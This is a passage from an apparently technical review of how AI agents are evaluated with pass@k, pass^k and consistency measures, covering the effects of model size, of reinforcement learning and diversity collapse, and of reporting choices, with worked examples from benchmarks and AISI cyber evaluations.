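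The best scores were between 0.67 and 0.71 at every model size. The spread between trials fell steadily with size, from 0.184 for the 27-billion-parameter model to 0.024 for the 397-billion-parameter model. The smaller model could produce a program about as good as the larger model's, but much less reliably. If the pass mark were a little below the best scores, the smaller model would probably pass some trials and fail others, while the larger model would pass nearly all of them.

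The paper attributes the narrower spread to "active parameters", the ones a model uses for each token, but the models tested don't fit this explanation. The 27B model uses all its parameters for every token, so it has the most active parameters, yet it had the widest spread. The 397B model activates only 17 billion. Across the models tested, the spread narrows as total size increases.

Liu and colleagues also rated the models with Elo scores, as in chess, by comparing the best program each had found after a given number of tokens. A 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning a comparison. At 500,000 tokens, the 397B model led the 27B model by 525 points. By 50 million tokens, the 27B model had gained 552 points and the 397B model had gained 278, which cut the lead to 251.

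Liu and colleagues prove that, if ties don't occur, the best of n independent attempts beats a single one with odds of n to one, so these leads can be converted into numbers of attempts. By this measure, the 397B model's lead was equivalent to about 20 attempts by the smaller model early on and about four at the end. At least on this task, then, how many attempts the larger model's lead equaled depended on the budget.

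Five trials is a small sample, although chance alone would seldom produce a nearly eightfold difference in spread. Testing only one task is a greater weakness. The models also differed in design, since the three larger ones activate only part of their parameters for each token. Different companies hosted the models as well.

### How often outcomes change between runs

Pass-or-fail results are available for many more models, but those models rarely differ only in size. Geng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models in *ScienceIDE* on 85 hard tasks in scientific simulation code, with an hour for each attempt. The agent had to repair a fault or write a missing part. For the 14 models with at least three valid attempts at every task, the first three attempts included both a success and a failure in 28.0% of model-task pairs.

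These counts determine the gap at k = 2. The unbiased estimator gives a gap of one third for any task with one or two successes in three attempts. The benchmark's gap is therefore the share of mixed tasks divided by three.

| Agent | Tasks with mixed results | Gap at k = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini | 33 of 85 | 12.9 points |
| Moonshot's Kimi | 29 of 85 | 11.4 points |
| OpenAI's Astra | 8 of 85 | 3.1 points |
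| Average of 14 agents | 28.0% | 9.3 points |

Astra had a pass@1 of 63.1%, while Gemini and Kimi were both below 40%. Astra's higher pass@1 does not seem to be the only reason for its smaller gap, because a second attempt would also recover a smaller share of its failures. That share is about 8% for Astra, while for Gemini it must be between about 15% and 22%, given the number of mixed tasks and a pass@1 below 40%. In Bjarnason and colleagues' coding runs, by contrast, the stronger agent recovered the larger share.

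The records of Astra's runs help explain the difference. On one task, all three attempts left out the same rule about when to keep the previous time step. On another, all three changed the same logarithm in a routine unrelated to the fault. Because Astra repeated its mistakes, more attempts under the same settings would probably have helped little on those tasks. But the comparison can't show whether size is responsible, because the three models have different makers and the agents did not all use the same scaffold.

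### Why small models can look consistent

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model attempted 165 general-assistant questions from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench five times. Accuracy climbed steadily over that period, but overall reliability improved only moderately on the airline tasks and barely on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

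Princeton's *Key Findings*, a summary of the same research, explains this by saying that larger models have more solution paths available and so vary more between runs. It concludes that scaling alone will not solve the problem. That may be right, but the way the study measures consistency of outcomes could produce the same pattern. The measure is

- outcome consistency = average of (2p − 1)²

This equals 1 minus four times the average of p(1 − p), and the average of p(1 − p) is the gap at k = 2. Outcome consistency is therefore another way of stating that gap. (With p estimated from five runs, the measure includes only four-fifths of the gap on average, so it comes out somewhat too high.)

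A task with a success rate of p = 5% has an outcome consistency of 0.81, the same as a task with p = 95%, while a task with p = 50% scores zero. A small model that fails almost everything will therefore look very consistent. If a larger version raises p from 5% to 50%, its outcome consistency will fall even though it has improved. On GAIA, consistency rose steadily with difficulty for some models and fell for others. This could happen if harder questions moved weak models from about 50% success toward 0%, and strong models from near 100% toward 50%.

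The study's overall consistency score also compares the agents' actions and resource use, which this formula doesn't cover, so larger models may really vary more in how they work. The researchers ran models at temperature 0 where they could, but had to run the reasoning models at their default settings. The extra randomness may have hidden some improvement in those models.

### Longer tasks

Task length can change which models look dependable. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) tested 10 open models on 396 tasks that would take a person from under five minutes to over two hours. Each model tried each task three times in each of two scaffolds. Some models moved several places in the ranking between the medium tasks and the longest ones. The average score with partial credit fell from 0.90 on the shortest software tasks to 0.44 on the longest, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 on document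 processing.

Khanal and colleagues sort models into tiers by capability, not by size. For each model, they divide the variance of success rates across long tasks (30 minutes to two hours) by the variance across short ones. The ratio was at least 2.37 for top-tier models and at most 1.26 for middle-tier models. They interpret a high ratio as a sign of capability, not instability.

This reading makes sense because the variance is mostly between tasks. A strong model solves nearly all the short tasks, so its success rates there hardly differ, but it solves some long tasks and fails others, so its success rates vary more there. A weaker model fails most of the long tasks, so its success rates on them vary little. The ratio doesn't measure the gap, though, because for a given pass@1, more variation between tasks means a smaller gap at k = 2. With only three runs per task in each scaffold, the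 estimated success rates also depend a good deal on chance.

Khanal and colleagues also record a "meltdown" when an agent's choice of tools suddenly becomes disorderly during a run. The top models had the highest rates, up to 19%, which they attribute to these models' more ambitious plans. If they are right, a stronger model may fail some attempts at a long task because it tries a more difficult approach, and fresh attempts could then help. But a plan that needs many different tools is hard to distinguish from a collapse with this measure.

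### Separating size from generation and training

Two models in Park and colleagues' data have almost the same pass@1 on AIME 2025, although one has eight times as many parameters. QwQ-32B scored 69.7% with one attempt and 90.0% with 32, and Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a newer model, scored 68.8% and 86.7%. The difference at 32 attempts is one problem out of 30. Newer training largely made up for the smaller size on both measures.

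Training can also change results when size stays the same. In Bjarnason and colleagues' R2E-Gym runs, DeepSWE-preview, a further-trained version of Qwen3-32B, beat the original by about 10 points. Comparisons between large and small models from different makers or years therefore mix the effects of training and size. Size itself can be ambiguous, since Qwen3-30B-A3B has 30 billion parameters but activates about 3 billion per token, fewer than the 4B model.

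A cleaner experiment would use several sizes from one family, with the same training data and methods, and run them in the same scaffold with the same interaction budget and temperature. It would need many tasks and enough attempts to draw most of each pass@k curve. The evaluator could then test the sideways shift directly:

1. Find the number of attempts, s, at which the smaller model's pass@s equals the larger model's pass@1.
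2. Compare the smaller model's pass@(s × k) with the larger model's pass@k for several larger values of k.

If s is 5, the smaller model's pass@20 should match the larger model's pass@4. A match would suggest that the larger model mainly succeeds more often on tasks the smaller one can already solve. If the larger model pulls ahead as k grows, it is solving tasks that the smaller one solves far less often than the shift predicts, which points to added capacity.

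This comparison needs a grader that rarely accepts wrong answers, because the smaller model gets more attempts and so more chances to pass by mistake. Without correction, these false positives would make the smaller model look closer to the larger one than it is.

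## How training changes the gap

Training changes an agent's chance of success by different amounts on different tasks, so pass@1 can rise while pass@k falls. Suppose a base model solves task A in 30% of its attempts and task B in 5%. After reinforcement learning, it solves task A in 90% of its attempts and task B in 0.2%.

| | pass@1 | pass@64 | Gap at k = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 17.5% | 98% | 81 points |
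| After training | 45.1% | 56% | 11 points |

The model is much better with one attempt than before training, but much worse with 64. Researchers disagree about how often reinforcement learning has this effect, and the results for agents differ from those for single answers.

### Where the base model overtakes

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether reinforcement learning lets a model solve problems that its base model can't. They compared base models with trained versions on mathematics, programming and questions about images, always with single answers. The trained models led at k = 1, but the base models typically caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them on every benchmark. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and physics questions, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about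 9 points ahead at k = 128.

After reinforcement learning, a 7-billion-parameter model had success rates near 100% on more Minerva problems and rates of 10% or 20% on fewer, but it also had a success rate of zero on more problems. On the 2024 AIME contest, the base model solved nearly every problem that the trained model did. In another training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 declined. Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning made existing solutions more frequent and that the base model limits what the trained model can solve. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's worked solutions, by contrast, raised the whole pass@k curve above the base model's.

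Later studies found similar patterns, though not always a crossing. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) tested factual recall and found that trained models led clearly up to k = 64, but their lead narrowed toward k = 256. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-14B's pass@1 by 2.1 points and lowered its pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. On a 30-problem test, that drop would be a single problem, from 20 solved to 19.

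Sampling settings may explain part of the crossing. Yue and colleagues used top-p sampling at 95%, which can prevent a correct token from ever being sampled once training makes a wrong one likely enough. When they raised the trained model's temperature until its output was as random as the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's, so lower randomness doesn't explain the whole difference.

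### Longer training and stricter grading

One reply is that the earlier training was too short. *ProRL* (2025) reported new patterns of reasoning after prolonged reinforcement learning. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the *ProRL* researchers suspected that other experiments had covered only one subject, such as mathematics, and had stopped before the model could explore. They also acknowledged some loss in pass@k.

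*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) gives some support to each side. After training seemed to have levelled off, another 2,000 steps raised accuracy under lenient grading from 30.0% to 40.8%. But the paper also examined 29 grade-school problems that a base model had failed and its trained version had solved. The base model solved all 29 within 64 samples. It solved these problems 23.5% of the time on average, so this second result is weak evidence about its limits. A single failure, even with the model's most likely answer, doesn't show that a problem is beyond its reach.

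*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) used a stricter selection, following only problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some of these became solvable during training, but a larger number of other problems stopped being solved as training continued, so the gains did not show in total pass@256. Some of the newly solved problems may be due to luck. If a model has a 0.2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has a 60% chance of failing all 256 attempts and a 40% chance of solving the problem in the next 256, even if the model hasn't changed. Running the base model a second time would show how many problems become solved by chance.

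The same paper varied which problems were used for training updates. Updating only on the hardest problems, those with no successes in eight sampled answers, raised pass@256 above the base model's on both benchmarks. Updating on problems with higher success rates could lower it. The drop in pass@k may therefore depend on the choice of problems and the length of training rather than on reinforcement learning itself.

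Wen and colleagues offer a different reply. They argue that grading only the final answer inflates the pass@k of base models, which often reach right answers through wrong reasoning. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt only if both the answer and the chain of thought (CoT, the reasoning a model writes before its answer) are correct. It uses the usual pass@k estimator, with the number of fully correct attempts in place of the number of right answers.

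One study compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained by reinforcement learning. When only the final answer had to be correct, the base model caught up as k grew. When the reasoning also had to be correct, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The models differed little on two easier problem sets, which the base model could solve with correct reasoning within a few tries. Training brought no improvement on Minerva, probably because many of its questions are about physics and the training used only mathematics.

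Wen and colleagues also explain how rewarding answers alone could improve reasoning. Let α be the chance that sound reasoning reaches the right answer, and β the chance that flawed reasoning does. If a share v of attempts reason soundly, the average score on the question is vα + (1 − v)β. GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method, compares each attempt with that average:

- sound attempts beat the average by (1 − v)(α − β)
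- flawed attempts fall short of it by v(α − β)

Sound reasoning therefore becomes more likely whenever α is greater than β. The argument covers only the training questions. Late in training, the model answered most of the easier ones correctly almost every time, but a substantial share of those answers still rested on faulty reasoning.

The stricter measure doesn't settle the dispute. A small language model judged the reasoning. That model could have created the trained model's lead by rejecting base-model solutions that were sound but untidy. Wen and colleagues tried to limit such errors by judging each solution several times and checking some of the hardest cases themselves. Yue and colleagues had also read solutions by hand. They examined six AIME problems that a base model solved in under 5% of attempts, and found at least one sound solution for five of them. They saw the same crossing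 in programming, where passing a full set of tests by luck is much harder than guessing a numerical answer.

### How diversity collapses

In diversity collapse, a model's attempts become more alike during training. Suppose a task has two correct routes, and the model takes route A in 5% of attempts and route B in 0.1%. If training samples eight attempts, route A appears at least once 34% of the time and route B only 0.8%. Training usually reinforces A alone, and B tends to lose probability because the probabilities of all routes must add to 1. Yu (2025) analyses this process in *Pass@k Metric for RLVR* and shows that the gap between pass@k and pass@1 disappears as the probability of the discovered route approaches 1.

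On that task, losing route B lowers neither score, since a model that always takes route A always succeeds. Pass@k for a whole benchmark falls only if p falls on other tasks. This can happen because all tasks share the same model weights. If route A is the habit of searching one file before making an edit, training on tasks where the habit works can also strengthen it on tasks that require searching the whole project. Yue and colleagues' data fit this explanation, as they show an increase in problems with no successes.

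In *Don't Let Gains FADE*, Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) tested how the balance between rewarding successes and penalizing failures affects collapse. They trained two models, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, on competitive programming problems. Correct solutions resembled one another more than failed ones did, so putting extra weight on successes quickly narrowed the models' outputs.

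Weighting failed attempts more heavily kept the model's output random and raised pass@1 quickly, but pass@100 eventually fell. The failed attempts had little in common, so their effects largely cancelled out and the updates changed the model in almost a single direction. Output entropy did not correlate with pass@100 across the training runs. Keeping a model's output random is therefore not enough to preserve the range of problems it can solve.

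Keeping the trained model close to its base model does not reliably preserve pass@k either. When Yue and colleagues added a penalty for moving away from the base model, pass@1 was similar to training without the penalty, but pass@128 was much lower.

### A search agent with 64 attempts

Yue and colleagues suggested that reinforcement learning might go further when a model interacts with an environment, because the interaction gives it new experience to learn from. Zhai and colleagues tested this by training their search agent on 200 questions in two ways. Reinforcement learning rewarded answers that were exactly correct, while fine-tuning used one scripted expert run per question, which searched for the two paragraphs containing the evidence.

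The table shows results on 100 new bridge questions, which need chained searches. Agents could make up to five searches per attempt. The last two columns compare which questions each agent solved at least once in 64 attempts.

| Agent | pass@1 | pass@64 | Distinct query sequences in 64 attempts | Gained from base | Lost from base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 36.3% | 77% | 40.1 | | |
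| Reinforcement learning | 33.5% | 81% | 45.5 | 5 | 1 |
| Fine-tuning | 27.4% | 73% | 14.7 | 3 | 7 |

The base model scored higher at k = 1, but the model trained with reinforcement learning overtook it near k = 4 and had its largest lead at k = 64. Zhai and colleagues interpret this result as an expansion of what the agent can do. On single answers, Yue and colleagues had found the opposite order, with the trained model ahead at small k and the base model ahead at large k.

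A sign test assumes that training made no difference, so each question solved by only one of the two agents is equally likely to favor either. Under that assumption, the chance of a split at least as uneven as 5 to 1 is 14/64, or 22%, so the gain over the base model could easily be luck. Reinforcement learning beat fine-tuning by 9 questions to 1, and the chance of a split at least that uneven is about 2%. This is better evidence, but Zhai and colleagues single it out as the sharpest of several comparisons, so the 2% somewhat overstates its strength. The fine-tuned agent lost to the base model by 7 questions to 3, and the chance of a split at least that uneven is 34%.

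The evidence that reinforcement learning helped is stronger if we include the comparison questions, where the agent also gained five and lost one. A combined split at least as uneven as 10 to 2 would occur by chance about 4% of the time. But comparison questions don't require chained searches, so the equal gain weakens the paper's claim that the expansion is specific to tasks that do. On the bridge questions, reinforcement learning also led by 71% to 67% at k = 64 when the agent could search only once per attempt, so that four-point advantage didn't depend on chaining searches.

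Other results show that such counts can change easily. The fine-tuned agent solved every mathematics problem the base model solved and five more, although neither agent was trained on mathematics. A version of the reinforcement-learning agent saved 150 steps before the end of training solved 78% of the bridge questions, only one more than the base model. Zhai and colleagues trained one model once with each method, so they can't show how much the results would vary between training runs.

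The comparison with fine-tuning has another weakness. Both methods used the same questions, but reinforcement learning took 55 hours and used 16,000 of the agent's own attempts, while fine-tuning took 12 minutes and used 200 scripted runs. The scripts followed nearly the same pattern each time, which may be why the fine-tuned agent's queries became so repetitive. More varied expert runs might have preserved more of the base model's diversity. The gap can grow even when training greatly reduces diversity. The fine-tuned agent's gap grew from 41 points to 46 because its pass@1 fell further than its pass@64.

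Zhai and colleagues call the mechanism "reweighting", meaning that reinforcement learning gave more probability to strategies that often led to right answers but added few new ones. On all five newly solved bridge questions, the base model had found the linking fact with its first search but had failed to use it properly in the second. This is hard to reconcile with their statement that the base model couldn't solve those questions in any number of attempts, and 64 failures don't show that its success probability p is zero.

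A larger search agent improved much more. *KARL* (2026) trained GLM 4.5 Air and measured max@k, the best score in k attempts. After three rounds of training, one attempt matched eight by the base model, and two attempts beat sixteen. This gain is somewhat larger than making each attempt worth eight, which would only have made two attempts equal sixteen. But Yue and colleagues often found that the base model overtook the trained one only at larger k, so sixteen attempts may be too few to show whether that happens here.

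### Trained agents need room to recover

In their study of multi-turn reinforcement learning, Zhu and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on four agent benchmarks. In FrozenLake, the agent crosses a grid while avoiding holes. In DeepCoder-MT, it writes a program, sees the test results and revises it. BFCL tests calls to software tools, and InterCode-SQL tests database queries. The table shows pass@8 before and after GRPO training, with a quarter of the maximum turns and with all of them.

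| Benchmark (maximum turns) | Model | Base, quarter | Trained, quarter | Base, full | Trained, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake (70) | 4B | 30.3% | 28.7% | 61.6% | 72.4% |
| FrozenLake (70) | 8B | 34.0% | 31.9% | 58.5% | 78.0% |
| DeepCoder-MT (10) | 4B | 34.0% | 29.2% | 48.3% | 59.0% |
| DeepCoder-MT (10) | 8B | 42.8% | 31.5% | 56.8% | 66.5% |
| BFCL (24) | 4B | 3.0% | 2.5% | 26.4% | 30.2% |
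| BFCL (24) | 8B | 4.8% | 3.8% | 37.8% | 45.0% |
| InterCode-SQL (10) | 4B | 23.1% | 23.1% | 33.5% | 46.0% |
| InterCode-SQL (10) | 8B | 29.8% | 27.0% | 40.8% | 49.4% |

With the full budget of turns, training added 4 to 20 points, and the trained agents stayed ahead as k rose to 128. Zhu and colleagues saw the same pattern with two other training methods, with two other models and on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench. Their evidence is much broader than that of Zhai and colleagues, whose experiment used five questions. But with a quarter of the turns, no trained agent beat its base model, and the 8B agent lost 11 points on DeepCoder-MT.

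The losses at small budgets seem to arise because ordinary training always gave the agents the full turn budget, which did little to encourage finishing early. Zhu and colleagues also trained agents with randomly chosen limits between 10% and 100% of the budget, and told them how many turns remained. On DeepCoder-MT, this raised the 8B agent's pass@8 at a quarter of the budget from 31.5% to 45.5%, above the base model's 42.8%. Its score with the full budget hardly changed.

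To see where the gains came from, the researchers sampled 16 next actions from each of the base and trained 4B models in the same states. They scored a FrozenLake move by how well an agent playing perfectly could do after it, and a DeepCoder-MT program by the share of tests it passed. The trained model chose better actions in only 42.8% of FrozenLake states and 46.8% of DeepCoder-MT states. The programming score may undervalue some useful actions, since a failed program can reveal what the tests require.

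After an error, the trained model chose the better action on 65.7% of FrozenLake states and 67.3% of DeepCoder-MT states. When both models continued to the end from the same errors, the trained model succeeded more often on FrozenLake (51.3% against 38.6%) and on DeepCoder-MT (38.5% against 22.9%).

The researchers had created those errors by making random bad moves or having a smaller model damage the code. But on BFCL, the trained model had a similar advantage on mistakes that agents had actually made. Starting from 191 failed tool calls, it corrected 41.4% with its next action, compared with 27.2% for the base model. Recovery takes extra turns, which helps explain why the advantage disappears under a tight budget.

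### How reweighting can widen the measured boundary

Better recovery can bring tasks within reach without making any new action possible. Suppose a task has 40 steps, and both models get each step right 80% of the time. An uncorrected error ends the attempt. If the base model corrects 27.2% of its errors and the trained model corrects 41.4%, as on BFCL, the results are:

| | pass@1 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|
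| Base model | 0.18% | 11% |
| Trained model | 0.68% | 36% |

The trained model would solve about three times as many tasks of this kind in 64 attempts, even though both models can take every action needed to succeed and their first choices are equally good. Training widens the measured boundary (the set of tasks solved at least once) only by making corrections more likely.

Zhu and colleagues' likelihood analysis on Terminal-Bench supports this explanation. They scored each action by the negative logarithm of its probability under the base model, so higher scores mean less likely actions. The average was 12.20 for the trained agent's actions and 10.25 for the base model's own, which corresponds to a factor of about seven in probability. The two sets of scores overlapped substantially, so a typical action by the trained agent was not unusual for the base model. Over 20 actions, though, a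 factor of seven per action would multiply to about 10^17.

The trained agent's complete successful runs were about e^228, or 10^99, times more likely under the trained model than under the base model. The difference remained large when the researchers compared runs of similar length. Even the base model's own successful runs were about e^26 times more likely under the trained model, as we would expect if training reinforced behavior that the base model already had.

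These enormous factors describe the exact wording of a run. An agent can solve the same task in many different words, so the factors don't measure the base model's chance of solving it. The comparison between actions and complete runs is also uneven, because the figures for runs include the agent's written reasoning as well as its actions. The analysis shows that familiar actions can form an unfamiliar run, but it doesn't measure how often the base model would produce a different run that works.

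Yue and colleagues found that a trained model's solutions to two AIME problems had ordinary perplexity under the base model, and inferred that the base model could already produce them. But perplexity measures average surprise per token, so small differences compound over a long answer. If one 1,000-token answer has a perplexity only 5% higher than another, it is less probable by a factor of about 10^21. Ordinary perplexity therefore doesn't show that the base model could produce the full solution in a realistic number of attempts. Yue and colleagues' direct counts of solved problems are better evidence.

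The single-answer and agent results may thus reflect the same process at different success rates. On many single-answer problems, the base model's p is high enough that a few hundred attempts include a correct one, so its pass@k catches up with the trained model's. On long agent tasks, p may be so low that all 128 attempts fail, and the trained agent stays ahead throughout the measured range. If reweighting is the whole explanation, the base model should eventually catch up on agent tasks too, though perhaps only after an impractical number of attempts.

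A test that takes less compute is to have the base model continue the trained agent's successful runs from partway through. If the base model almost never gets past a particular stage, training has probably added a capability needed there.

### Training for pass@k itself

Since ordinary reinforcement learning can lower pass@k, several groups have tried training for pass@k directly. For one task, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Differentiating with respect to the model's weights gives

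- gradient of pass@k = k(1 − p)^(k−1) × gradient of p

Training for pass@k multiplies the weight a task receives in ordinary pass@1 training by k(1 − p)^(k−1), where p is the probability that one attempt succeeds. An attempt decides whether a set of k succeeds only if the other k − 1 all fail, which has probability (1 − p)^(k−1). The factor of k is there because any of the k attempts could be the decisive one.

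Multiplying this weight by p gives the chance that exactly one of the k attempts succeeds. Decugis and colleagues describe a pass@8 training method that credits a correct attempt only when the other seven fail. The table shows the weight and this chance for k = 8.

| p | Weight compared with pass@1 | Chance of exactly one success in eight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 7.9 | 0.8% |
| 1% | 7.5 | 7.5% |
| 5% | 5.6 | 28% |
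| 12.5% | 3.1 | 39% |
| 26% | 1.0 | 26% |
| 50% | 0.06 | 3% |
| 90% | almost 0 | almost 0 |

Training for pass@8 gives more weight than pass@1 training to tasks whose single-attempt success rate, p, is below about 26%, and less to tasks above that. The gap between pass@8 and pass@1 also peaks at about 26%, because its slope with respect to p is the pass@8 weight minus 1. Training for pass@8 therefore puts its extra weight on the tasks where raising p widens the gap.

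Yu argues that this makes pass@k a useful diagnostic but a poor training objective. When p is close to zero, the formula gives the task its greatest weight, but training usually samples no successes, so the signal is missing where exploration is most needed. When p is high, the weight approaches zero, so training does little to make the model more reliable.

The first part of this argument applies equally to pass@1, since training with it also gets no signal from a group with no successes. When a rare success does appear, pass@8 gives it nearly eight times as much weight as pass@1 does. Yu is right that changing the objective doesn't help the model find its first success, but this doesn't make pass@k worse than pass@1 on hard tasks. The loss of signal at high p hurts users who get only one attempt, but it may help prevent diversity collapse, because training stops reinforcing solutions to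 tasks the model already solves.

Yu also points out that the gradients of pass@1 and pass@k always point in the same direction, but this holds for each task separately. Across a batch, the two objectives weight tasks differently, so their combined updates can point in different directions. For example, a change to the model that helps an easy task and hurts a hard one may raise the batch's average pass@1 but lower its average pass@8.

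Decugis and colleagues also found that concentrating on hard tasks made updates more informative but noisier, because fewer attempts contributed. Their method, FADE, begins training with hard problems and an even balance between successes and failures, then moves toward medium-difficulty problems and puts more weight on suppressing failures. In their tests on programming and mathematics, FADE gave the best combination of accuracy and diversity across the values of k they measured.

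Another approach is to reward diversity separately. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, gave correct mathematics answers a bonus for using wording or formulas that differed from those in the other answers in their group. Because only correct answers were eligible, the model couldn't earn the bonus by failing in unusual ways. The largest improvement in pass@32 was 6.7 points on AIME 2025, or two problems out of 30.

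A diversity bonus still depends on the model first finding a correct answer, so it can more easily preserve a second way to solve a task than discover the first. For agents, the household-task experiments by Fu and colleagues suggest that the benefit may appear only when conditions change, not in pass@k on the ordinary tasks.

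## Choosing and reporting the right figure

The right figure depends on what happens to an agent's failed attempts, and on whether anyone can tell which attempts succeeded.

### Matching the figure to the decision

| How people use the agent | Figure | What k stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Someone can check every attempt cheaply, and failures do no harm | pass@k | Attempts the user would pay for |
| A risk assessment asks what a persistent user could obtain | pass@k | Attempts that user could afford |
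| A system makes several attempts and must return one answer | Selected accuracy, with pass@1 and pass@k beside it | Attempts per answer |
| The agent works unattended | pass@1 and pass^k | How often the same task comes up |

The first row applies to a mathematician with a proof checker, because a wrong proof wastes only computing time. In the third row, pass@k is only an upper limit on what the selector can achieve.

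Pass^k measures how often an agent solves the same task in all k attempts, which is easy to confuse with how often it would solve k different tasks. The all-or-nothing agent, which always solves 30% of tasks and never solves the rest, has a pass^5 of 30%. Its chance of solving five tasks drawn at random from a large pool is 0.3^5, or about 0.2%, the same as for the agent with p = 0.3 on every task.

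A shop with varied requests should therefore use pass@1 to predict how many will go wrong, and pass^k to help decide what to do about them. If the agent always succeeds on some requests and always fails on the others, the shop can find out which ones fail and send those to staff. Sorting requests this way doesn't help if p is 0.3 on every request, because the agent is equally likely to fail on each one.

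### Pass^k in customer service

Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k because a customer-service agent receives the same request many times, in different words, and usually gets one chance with each customer. In their main tests, the agent ran at temperature 0 and could take at most 30 actions. The simulated customer ran at temperature 1.0, so much of the variation between attempts came from the customer.

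The best agent, built on GPT-4o, had a pass@1 of 61.2% on the retail tasks and 35.2% on the airline tasks. Its pass^8 on retail was below 25%, which is poor for a shop but far above the 2% expected for eight straight successes if every task had a 61.2% success rate. The difference arises because GPT-4o handled some requests reliably and others only occasionally.

For any agent, pass^k lies between two limits:

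- (pass@1)^k, if p is the same on every task
- pass@1, if the agent is all-or-nothing

These limits help in reading a leaderboard that gives only an average. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 99.3%, the highest on LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* leaderboard, which covers the telecom tasks of the successor benchmark τ²-bench. If that is its true pass@1, its pass^8 is at least 94.5%, so these tasks leave little room to measure consistency. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro scores 72.9%, the highest of the only four models on LLM Stats' *TAU3-Bench* leaderboard. Its pass^8 could be anywhere from 8% to 73%.

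Some benchmarks publish both figures, and the ranking can depend on which one the reader uses. On CAR-bench's *Dev Set Leaderboard*, GPT-5.2 has a pass@1 of 68% and Claude Opus 4.6 has 67%, a difference that could easily be noise. But Opus has a pass^3 of 58% and GPT-5.2 has 53%. Anyone choosing an agent for unattended work would probably prefer Opus, although its pass^3 ranges from 80% on the basic tasks to 46% on the disambiguation tasks.

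### A risk assessment with ten attempts

The UK's AISI reports how many attempts each model gets when it tests models' hacking skills. One of its tests, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a person an estimated 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

AISI also counted the progress made in failed attempts. It reported that Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. It also plotted steps completed against tokens used, with the range across runs. A pass-or-fail score would be the same for an attempt that stopped at step 31 and one that stopped at step 2.

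Three successes in ten attempts give quite different figures for different purposes:

| pass@1 | pass@3 | pass@5 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 71% | 92% | 0.8% |

For a risk assessment, the pass@5 of 92% is more relevant than the pass@1 of 30% if an attacker can make five independent attempts. With only ten runs, though, the 95% interval for p is 7% to 65%, which puts pass@5 anywhere from 29% to 99%. The attempts may also not be independent in a real attack, since a failed intrusion can alert the defenders. This would matter less to an attacker with many possible targets.

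A newer version of Mythos Preview later finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished a second simulation, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had finished Cooling Tower before. AISI concluded that its estimates can change with later versions of the same model. The rise from 3 to 6 on The Last Ones is weak evidence by itself that the newer version is better, because two equally good versions would differ by at least that much about 37% of the time, but the Cooling Tower result also suggests an improvement.

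By December 2026, repeated attempts were no longer needed to show what the best models could do on a harder test. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both models succeeded in every completed run, and GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed 11 runs before an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes out of 12 put its p above about 78%, so an attacker would rarely need a second try. But AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards. A member of the public would also have to get past those safeguards, and the chance of doing so would need its own pass@k.

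### Errors that distort comparisons

Poor reporting is common. When Zhu and colleagues assessed ten popular agent benchmarks, they found limitations in how all ten reported results.

Many papers report pass@1 from a single run of each task, and Bjarnason and colleagues found that too few state how many runs they used. A single run gives the right pass@1 on average, but it gives no estimate of the noise, the gap between pass@1 and pass@k, or pass^k.

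Publishing the best of several runs biases the reported score upward. If scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points from run to run, the best of five will be about 1.7 points too high on average and the best of ten about 2.3. The best of DeepSWE-preview's ten runs in R2E-Gym scored 37.0%, against an average of 34.4%. Readers can't correct for this bias if a paper doesn't mention the other runs.

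Comparing models' scores at different k can make one model look better when it isn't. In R2E-Gym, DeepSWE-preview's pass@5 of 52.9% is 18 points higher than Devstral-2's pass@1 of 34.9%, but their pass@1 scores differ by only half a point.

Comparing models at different temperatures can also mislead, but using one temperature for every model is not always fair. At temperature 0 in the same scaffold, DeepSWE-preview scored 19.2%, while Qwen3-32B, the model it came from, scored 22.3%. At the temperatures their developers recommend, DeepSWE-preview led 34.4% to 23.9%. A report should state the settings in either case.

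The interaction budget can also reverse a ranking. In the multi-turn training experiments described earlier, a trained coding agent scored 10 points higher than its base model with the full number of turns, but 11 points lower with a quarter of them.

The choice of scaffold raises the same problem. Terminal-Bench calls for five attempts at each task and publishes a margin of error with each score. On version 2.1, GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% in OpenAI's scaffold, and Claude 5 Fable scored 83.1% in Anthropic's. In the benchmark's own scaffold, Fable scored 80.4% and GPT-5.5 scored 78.2%. The margins of error are about 2 points, so neither lead is secure, but a table that left out the scaffold could show either model ahead.

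### Errors that overstate what users will get

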